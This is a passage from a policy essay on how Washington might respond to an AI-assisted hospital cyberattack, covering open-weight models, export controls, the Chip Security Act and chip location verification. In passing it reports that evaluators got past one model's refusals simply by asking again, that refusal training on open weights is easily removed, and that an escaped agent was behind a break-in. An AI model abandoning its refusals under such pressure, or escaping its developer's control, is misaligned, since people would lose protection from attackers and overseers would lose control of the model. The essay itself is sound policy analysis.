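Open models still affect the answer because they weaken the argument for restricting closed ones. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two tests that officials could apply. Under an incremental-risk test, they ask whether a model lets an adversary do much more than other available models already allow. Under a capability-based test, they restrict any model with a dangerous ability, however common that ability is. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, in effect applies the incremental-risk test to the June order. Cody concludes that the order did little for national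 security, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, although it had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The argument is stronger when the substitute is an open model, because its developer cannot withdraw it after release, as OpenAI could have withdrawn GPT-5.5.

Hoefer takes the capability-based test seriously too, because nobody can "un-export" an ability that has already spread and because the test is much easier to administer. After patients had died, officials would probably apply it, because few would want to tell the families that the gang could have used something else.

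Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was briefly a closed model. Moonshot announced it on 24 October 2026 and offered it only through its own apps and API until it published the weights on 4 November. If the gang had used it during those eleven days, Moonshot could have closed the gang's account, but the US government could not have ordered it to. US officials would have had to ask the Chinese government or rely on Moonshot's wish to keep its foreign customers. With a European developer, they could ask the European Commission to use its powers under the AI Act.

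The United States has some leverage over a Chinese host if the host wants American chips. Since January 2026, Commerce has considered licences for some AI chips to China case by case. The buyer must screen its customers and block unauthorised remote access, and BIS also requires a list of remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A gang elsewhere would not appear on that list. After an attack, Commerce could refuse the host's next licence or demand broader customer checks, and neither step would require a new chip feature.

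### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot shut the model off or recall the copies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that the developer also can no longer monitor users, ban them, or update its safeguards as people find ways around them. The developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can often reverse that training easily. AISI's testers did not need to do so with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task, because they got past the refusals by asking a few more times. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on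 capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

An emergency shutdown power such as the AI Kill Switch Act therefore could not have stopped the gang if it was running its own copy. Many people instead pay a hosting company to run the open model, and that company can keep logs and close accounts just as the developer of a closed model can. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access to models are often the best point of control. Controls on those firms would catch a careless criminal, but a gang capable of disabling a hospital network could probably set up its own server.

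If the open model is American, the government can regulate its developer, but a legal duty will have little effect unless it applies before release. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Congress could require a company in Amazon's position to test such a model before release, remove some of its abilities, or withhold it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers, like others, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

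Moonshot has published a useful test of how much such a duty might achieve. The company found that its model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws, partly because the general coding data contained security material, so it removed that material from two stages of training for the public release. It then asked the released model and a version trained without the removal to take control of software such as the Linux kernel using recently disclosed flaws. The version trained without the removal solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0 per cent. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this a rare with-and-without comparison but notes that outsiders cannot check the benchmark. The failure rate doubled, but the hospital gang would still have had a model that solved about four in five tasks.

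The gang could also have ignored American models. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one on 3 December 2026, so a strict American rule on releases would have hindered the gang very little at that date. An August article in Just Security argues that universities, startups and governments that cannot afford closed systems would build on Chinese models if the United States shut down its own open-weight developers.

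### Why the case does not simply pass to the chips

If nobody can switch off a model, governments could instead regulate the machines that run it. This would be difficult because a frontier model may need only a few GPUs to run, compared with the 10,000 to 100,000 that Barnett estimates it may need to train.

An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them can hold a leading open model's terabyte of weights, with some memory left for computation. Newer models are larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so it would need at least ten H200s, which in practice means two servers.

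A monitoring rule meant to catch large training runs could start at 1,000 chips and still cover every site able to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. To cover the hospital gang, the rule would have to start at about eight chips, and it would then apply to university laboratories, small companies and perhaps the hospital's own computing department. Barnett, who favours strict controls on hardware, thinks containing a dangerous model in this way may be prohibitively difficult.

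The computing involved is also too small to stand out. In one of AISI's simulated network attacks, a run of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) cost roughly $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. If a rented chip costs $3 an hour, $1,000 pays for an eight-chip server for less than two days. A large cloud company has thousands of customers who use more than that.

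Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. A chip mandate that exempts gaming computers, as its supporters promise, would not cover models run on them.

If the gang ran a Chinese open-weight model on lawfully bought chips, location checks and workload attestation would have been of little use. Only chip features that let an authority block particular models or jobs on every small server could have stopped it, and nobody has built those at scale.

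If the attacker used smuggled chips, a location check might at least have exposed the smuggler before the attack. But officials have been reluctant to shut down hardware that is already running. On 31 May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the company puts them. Data centres that may have received such chips without a licence still do not have to stop using them for now, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

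Chip controls could do more earlier, while the Chinese company was training its model, because 10,000 diverted chips are much harder to hide than eight. If the company had trained on smuggled hardware, or rented American chips in a third country, better enforcement might have delayed the model or made it weaker.

Commerce could use chip licences to discourage developers from publishing model weights. Under the January policy, a licensed buyer that rents out computing must ensure that model weights trained on the chips do not go to users not listed in the licence, unless BIS authorises it, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Publishing weights gives them to everyone, so on its face this condition would forbid a developer from releasing the weights of a model trained on such a service. Commerce would have to prove which chips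 the developer had used, and attestation records would help. The condition would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka measures how far an open model trails closed ones by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. The gap grows every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights.

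Open models trail closed ones by more in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's July estimate of the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The lower figure comes from short tasks that each test one skill, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model must break into step by step, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, almost seven months older. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of those tests. Its networks also lacked the active defenders that a well-run hospital's network would have.

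Suppose that in January 2027 a closed model becomes the first able to carry out the hospital attack with little human help. At the October lag, an open model could do the same in July or August. Congress has rarely passed a safety law that quickly unless it already had a nearly finished bill, and companies then need time to comply. If a gang misused the closed model in February, legislators might spend the spring drafting duties for its developer, and anyone might be able to download an equivalent before those duties applied.

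Attacks that need only the abilities of early 2026 could already come from an open model. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks GLM-5.3 has passed the level that Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed in April, when some commentators warned of disaster if criminals obtained it. Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures that people were calling "Black October". Though nervous about it, Lambert still thought strong open models would speed up existing cyber risks rather than transform them, partly because an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox flaw, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

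If Lambert is right, open models may cause many ordinary break-ins but no single catastrophe. Each break-in would be a weak focusing event, and legislators would find it easier to pay for better security than to agree that AI was responsible.

The lag in ability may also overstate how long criminals have to wait. A closed model that could plan the hospital attack might refuse to, or its developer might ban the gang, so an open model could be the first that the gang can use freely. Misuse is therefore more likely than loss of control to involve an open model, since an agent that escapes its developer's control is more likely to be an unreleased closed model, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach these scores privately before releasing anything.

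### What governments have done about open-weight models

Washington has mostly avoided restricting open weights directly. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule covered the weights of some closed models but excluded any model whose developer had published its weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. The Next Web reports that the Trump administration's voluntary framework for showing the government new models also leaves out open ones.

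Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the idea of acting against Chinese models. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on Axios' reporting, the Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence. By then, officials were also considering limits on government purchasing and security warnings that would discourage companies from using the models.

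Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies quickly signed an open letter against "premature restrictions", warning that these could weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. It had not done so by mid-October, when Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, described a mixture of purchasing bans, technical defences against copying, and support for American open models.

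In November, Reuters reported that officials were considering an even milder measure, which would require companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen model in its customer service, to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries the report, says that officials wanted to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing. An attack that killed hospital patients would make angering either one less of a concern. The same proposals would still be the most readily available, and I would expect officials to return to the Entity List first.

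On 16 November Commerce issued a rule, effective immediately, on Chinese use of American chips in other countries. Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Exporters also face extra case-by-case licensing for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. The rule followed suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had diverted Nvidia chips to China, but The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had reported in August that officials were already working on it. This was the 2026 case most favourable to an export mandate, since it involved China and suspected smuggling, yet Commerce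 chose customer checks and licences over requiring a feature in the chip.

All these measures would affect lawful users much more than the gang, which would ignore a ban and keep its copy. China's government was best placed to prevent the release. Uren reports that Beijing was weighing export restrictions on its own AI technology, including open-weight models. If China stopped its laboratories from publishing their best weights, open models would probably fall further behind, since the best of them are Chinese, but existing copies would keep working.

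Britain and its closest intelligence partners have put more effort into defence. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyberattacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep AI's offensive abilities away from criminals. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

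### Chips made in China

An American mandate would cover the chips that American companies design, which are most of the world's supply. Since 2022, 72 per cent of global AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. But Huawei and other Chinese companies also make AI chips, and they would not have to add a feature that Congress required.

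The United States claims authority over some chips that foreign companies make with American software or equipment. It used this power in 2020 to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, from making chips for Huawei. Officials can use it to forbid a sale or punish a company that breaks the rule, but not to make Huawei install a location check in a chip it sells in Shenzhen.

This limit matters much more for running models than for training them. China's shortage of advanced chips makes it harder for its companies to train the next frontier model, so American export controls can still slow them down. But the hospital gang needs only one or two servers, and China can make enough chips for many such servers. A mandate strict enough to stop the gang on American hardware would give the gang and some ordinary buyers a reason to use Chinese hardware instead.

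### The five cases compared

The last column of the table is a judgement about what the US government would do in the first few months after the attack. It is based mainly on officials' existing powers and their actions in 2026. No government has yet faced any of these attacks. Better hospital security could have helped in all five cases, so the table leaves it out.

| System the gang used | Rule that could have stopped the attack | What Washington could impose | Likeliest first response (judgement) |
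|---|---|---|---|
| US closed model | Model-level: monitoring and account bans | Orders within days, and testing or reporting duties by statute | An order to the developer, then lawsuits and new duties on developers |
| Foreign closed model | Model-level, if the host's own government required it | Limits on American use of the model and on chip sales to its host | Entity listing or a ban, with diplomatic pressure |
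| US open-weight model | Model-level, before release, and probably only in part | Testing and release duties for later models | Hearings and pressure for release duties, with more money for hospital security |
| Chinese open-weight model, lawful chips | A Chinese rule on release, or customer checks if the gang rented its computing | Restrictions on American companies that use or host the model | A ban or Entity listing, then tighter cloud rules |
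| Chinese open-weight model, smuggled chips | The same, or a location check if the gang could get no other chips | Stricter export licences, and location checks on exported chips | Tighter export licensing, with a better chance of an export mandate than in the other four cases |

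## Whether the hardware and the votes would be ready

Congressional leaders have agreed to put an export mandate, the Chip Security Act, into the annual defence bill, and software that could satisfy it already runs on chips in use. No bill proposes a general mandate, and most of the features it would need are still only designs. If the hospital attack happened in the spring of 2027, legislators could tighten or speed up the export rule within weeks, but a general mandate would have to wait until engineers had developed those features.

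### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026. It would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced AI chips, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them to a country of concern. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations, and pings, which are timed signals that put an upper limit on how far away a chip could be.

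Commerce would choose among them, and its choice would affect how soon officials noticed smuggling. Suppose Commerce requires yearly audits and a reseller in Malaysia buys 500 chips. If the inspector comes in March and the reseller ships the chips to Shenzhen in April, officials might not notice for eleven months. A weekly ping would go unanswered within days, though officials would still have to find out whether the chips had moved or were only switched off. Rehman objects that the text asks for "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors arrive at random or at very short notice. Attestations look weakest, because a smuggler can sign a false one.

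The committee's text gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The original bill allowed 180 days, and Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry explains the change. The mechanism must work "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. Both phrases help the chipmakers, because Commerce could demand firmware that exists now but would have little basis for demanding a feature that nobody has built.

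Another clause concerns kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. It says nobody may read the act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality. A chipmaker could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and Congress could still require one in a later law. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a safety advocacy group, quotes the clause but overstates it in concluding that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and geofencing.

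### From committee to the defence bill

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) compare the two versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

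Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person whose approval the sponsors needed. He signed off on 3 December, shortly before opening a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico describing this as Scott's first sign of support for the measures.

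By 4 December negotiators had agreed to include the act, but they had not published the final text and it was not yet law. Late changes are possible. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill. Still, the blog essay's 20 per cent estimate for a location-verification clause in the defence bill now looks far too low.

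The two companion bills do more to limit China's computing power. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months, and would also target Chinese firms that rent advanced chips in other countries. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

Chip smuggling to China, not AI misuse, drove all this. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and South-East Asian intermediaries. In November, a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed greatly increased support for the bills.

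The act would be a modest base for a broader mandate after an incident, and the records kept under it would be the most reusable part. CSET recommends that one body be responsible for tracking where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. If Commerce followed this advice, investigators who seized the hospital attackers' processors could look them up in the register. Congress could later extend the register to American buyers by changing a few words of the statute.

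To control what domestic chips computed, Congress would have to override the assurance about kill switches. Supporters have used that assurance to answer the bill's critics, and legislators who abandoned it a year later would seem to prove the critics right. Many Republicans would probably then stop supporting the bill.

### Which mechanisms work now

CSET judged location verification methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are, and found pings and physical inspections the most feasible. Pings are more robust than inventory software, video inspections or inspections by mail, and they become cheaper than site visits as the number of chips grows. Inspectors would then follow up on suspicious cases.

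Researchers have demonstrated pings on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. It cites an estimate that a full rollout could take as little as six months, which would fit within the act's one-year limit.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to the CSET figure in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travelling at the speed of light covers that distance and back in roughly a fifth of a millisecond. Network delays can easily be longer than that, so the system has to be well calibrated to reach even this accuracy. A 20-mile error is small enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but too large to tell apart two warehouses in Singapore.

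Some data centres have no internet connection, often for security reasons, and would need inspections instead. Alternatively, neighbouring machines could confirm that they are still together. A smuggler would then have to move the whole group, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. This check would not show where the group was, however.

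In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said in November that when he spoke privately with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it, Newsroom America reports.

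Nvidia's conduct is better evidence than Foster's memory of a conversation. On 30 November the company said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). It estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). This makes the word "infeasible" hard to defend, at least for Nvidia's chips.

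It is fairer to call Fleet Intelligence untested. It was built to help willing customers manage their machines, and nobody has shown publicly how it performs against a smuggler trying to fool it. Nvidia has not given a start date for the new requirement. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, which is why CSET wants an independent operator, certified by BIS, to run the servers that send the pings and collect the reports.

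*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Washington think tank IAPS, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET is less optimistic, calling the cost feasible but "non-trivial".

Even a system that works well mostly produces leads, and BIS has few people to follow them. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, told Transformer that the usual smuggler is a shell company in a third country that imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Officials would then learn from a failed ping that 500 chips were missing, but the company responsible would no longer exist. The information would still be useful, particularly if it stopped the same people from buying more.

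The mechanisms for a general mandate are much further behind. Transformer reports an estimate that major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, not counting the time to test whether the new feature survives an attack by a determined owner. The table's judgements about those mechanisms are based mostly on hardware governance studies by O'Gara and colleagues and by Ansari.

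| Mechanism | State in December 2026 | Main obstacle | Which mandate it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Usable now | Too few inspectors, and visits that owners can predict | Export |
| Company attestations | Usable now | The owner can lie | Export |
| Pings | Working software on many chips, but no independent system | Silent chips and faked distances | Export |
| Renewable licences | Designs, with some commercial precedents | Security against the owner, and buyers' fear of a shutdown | General |
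| Workload attestation | Simple counts look achievable, and proofs about safety tests do not yet | Harmful and harmless work look alike | General |
| Cluster limits | Designs | Better training over slow connections | General |

### The chips already sold

A mandate on new chips does not cover chips already sold, but the faster the world adds computing power, the faster the old chips' share of it shrinks. Suppose total computing power doubles every D months, every chip sold after the deadline complies, no earlier chip does, and all the old chips stay in use. Then t months after the deadline, the old chips provide 2^(−t/D) of the total, and the compliant share is 1 − 2^(−t/D).

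With a doubling time of ten months (D = 10), the total a year after the deadline (t = 12) is about 2.3 times its size at the deadline, and about 56 per cent of it complies. The ten-month doubling time is an illustrative assumption. The compliant share would be about 70 per cent with a doubling time of seven months and about 45 per cent with fourteen. Retiring old chips would raise all these shares a little.

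The share makes a mandate look more effective than it would be, because it is measured from the deadline rather than from the day legislators voted. With a one-year deadline and the same ten-month doubling, sellers would keep shipping chips without the feature, and the computing power outside the rule would more than double before the rule took effect. A general mandate that needed redesigned chips might have a three-year deadline. By then the stock of chips without the feature would be about twelve times what it was when the law passed, and buyers who disliked the feature would have had three years to stock up.

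Updating old chips would change this more than anything else. If owners installed compliant firmware on 80 per cent of the old computing power, the compliant share a year after the deadline would be 91 per cent instead of 56. Location checks suit this approach because a company with nothing to hide gains something by agreeing to them. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at a company that supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told CRN he would readily adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approved for chips. Few owners would volunteer to install a lock that could turn off their machines, so a government would have to find a way to compel them.

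Smugglers and their customers would be the least likely to install an update, so the chips left without it would disproportionately be theirs. Fleet Intelligence already covers 100,000 chips, but Barnett's upper estimate for training a single frontier model is about that many.

An export-only rule would cover much less. Epoch AI estimates that at most 28 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 is outside the United States, and that figure includes chips that China makes for itself. The table shows what each version of the rule would cover a year after the deadline, assuming that the ten-month doubling time holds and the American share stays the same.

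| Rule | Share of the world's AI computing power that complies |
|---|---|
| All new chips | 56% |
| All new chips, and updates to 80% of old ones | 91% |
| New chips outside the US only | At most 16% |
| New chips outside the US, and updates to 80% of old ones there | At most 26% |

The low figures in the last two rows don't matter much for catching smugglers, because officials aren't looking for chips in Virginia, but the figures matter a great deal if someone proposes using the act against misuse in general.

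None of the four versions would stop the hospital gang, which could find the few chips it needs outside the rule even at 91 per cent coverage. A mandate would begin to affect large training runs well before it covered most of the world's hardware, because frontier model developers want the newest chips, which are the most likely to comply.

### Supporters and opponents

Concern about China unites the Chip Security Act's supporters. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls the bill a practical way to learn where America's most strategically important chips end up. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, backs all three chip bills, and Faisal quotes her as saying "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Safety groups also support the Chip Security Act. The Center for AI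 Safety Action Fund describes it as requiring companies to prove where their chips are, without a government tracker.

Some supporters would also profit from the act. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that pings would probably be the main technique under the act, and GeoComply sells location-checking technology. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but chip mandates, like train control mandates, create suppliers who benefit and can lobby to keep them.

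Chipmakers led the opposition. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, a technology trade group, complained to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about "burdensome" tracking and asked for a full technical review before any legislation. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports Nvidia's view that chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them. This is a serious objection to renewable licences, but a tracking ping can't switch a chip off. Nvidia's more relevant fear was that foreign customers would distrust chips with either feature.

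As recently as September 2026, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill (Mills 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). By 30 November, Nvidia was promising to implement Commerce's new rules on remote access and asking Congress to write them into law. The scandal explains most of the change. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille 2026) calls the remote-access rule the first policy response to it. On 3 December, Huang told the Senate that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

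Nvidia also has less reason than before to resist stricter export checks. They threaten fewer sales now that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China. A general mandate, though, would affect all its customers.

Cloud companies abroad mostly worry about delay. Rudometkin said that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and that the new rules risked "vilifying an entire region". The largest American cloud companies have less reason to fight an act that does not affect their domestic data centres. A general mandate would put a government feature inside those data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google would very likely oppose it.

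Other critics doubt that tracking can work at all. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argued in 2025 that the bill did not match how companies build, deploy and move chips. The example of 500 chips sold through a reseller that vanished suggests the complaint has some merit, though CSET's proposal for a single responsible body is meant to solve this problem.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to explore location verification for advanced chips, but the same year the White House helped Nvidia defeat the Gain AI Act. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location checks make sense only if the government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and he doubted that it would for much longer. That doubt looks less justified now that Commerce has tightened its rules on South-East Asia, but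 those rules came during a scandal and may not outlast it.

Beijing has its own objections. In 2025 Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of Nvidia's processors, after the bill had drawn attention to location tracking. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes Beijing's reaction in July, when lawmakers moved to add the three bills to the defence bill. China can discourage its companies from buying American chips lawfully, and it can tell other governments that American hardware is a means of surveillance. If enough of them believed this, they might turn to Huawei. For now that threat is a weak argument against location checks, because Chinese chips are scarcer and slower, but it would be a much stronger argument against a licence that Washington could refuse to renew.

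### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats take control of both houses in January. If the final defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, the new Congress will spend its first year watching Commerce implement the act. If negotiators drop it, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, probably in a friendlier Senate. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the Banking Committee, is already referring to "Chairman Elizabeth Warren", and predicted that she and several Republicans on the committee would pursue the issue even if President Trump pressed his party to drop it, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*.

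Talking Points Memo suggests that a bill on chip exports might win the two-thirds majority in both houses needed to override a veto. Trump would also find it awkward to veto a defence bill over its chip provisions. Congress overrode his veto of a defence bill in January 2021.

If the president opposed a general mandate, it would need the same two-thirds, and the people who agree about exports disagree about almost everything else. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces the 3 December hearing, where Scott called AI a global race that America must not lose. Warren said the country needed to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for that in the coming Congress. Both want to keep chips out of China, but only Warren's position gives a reason to control chips inside the United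 States, and she did not propose doing so.

The hospital attack might win Warren more votes for duties on developers, since much of the legislation already takes that approach. It would win votes for a general chip mandate only if some Republicans stopped seeing controls on American computing as helping China. Scott came a little closer to this than expected when he asked whether companies like Nvidia could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". But he was talking about where the chips go, and a Republican could accept perpetual oversight of Nvidia's exports and still reject any oversight of what American customers do with the chips.
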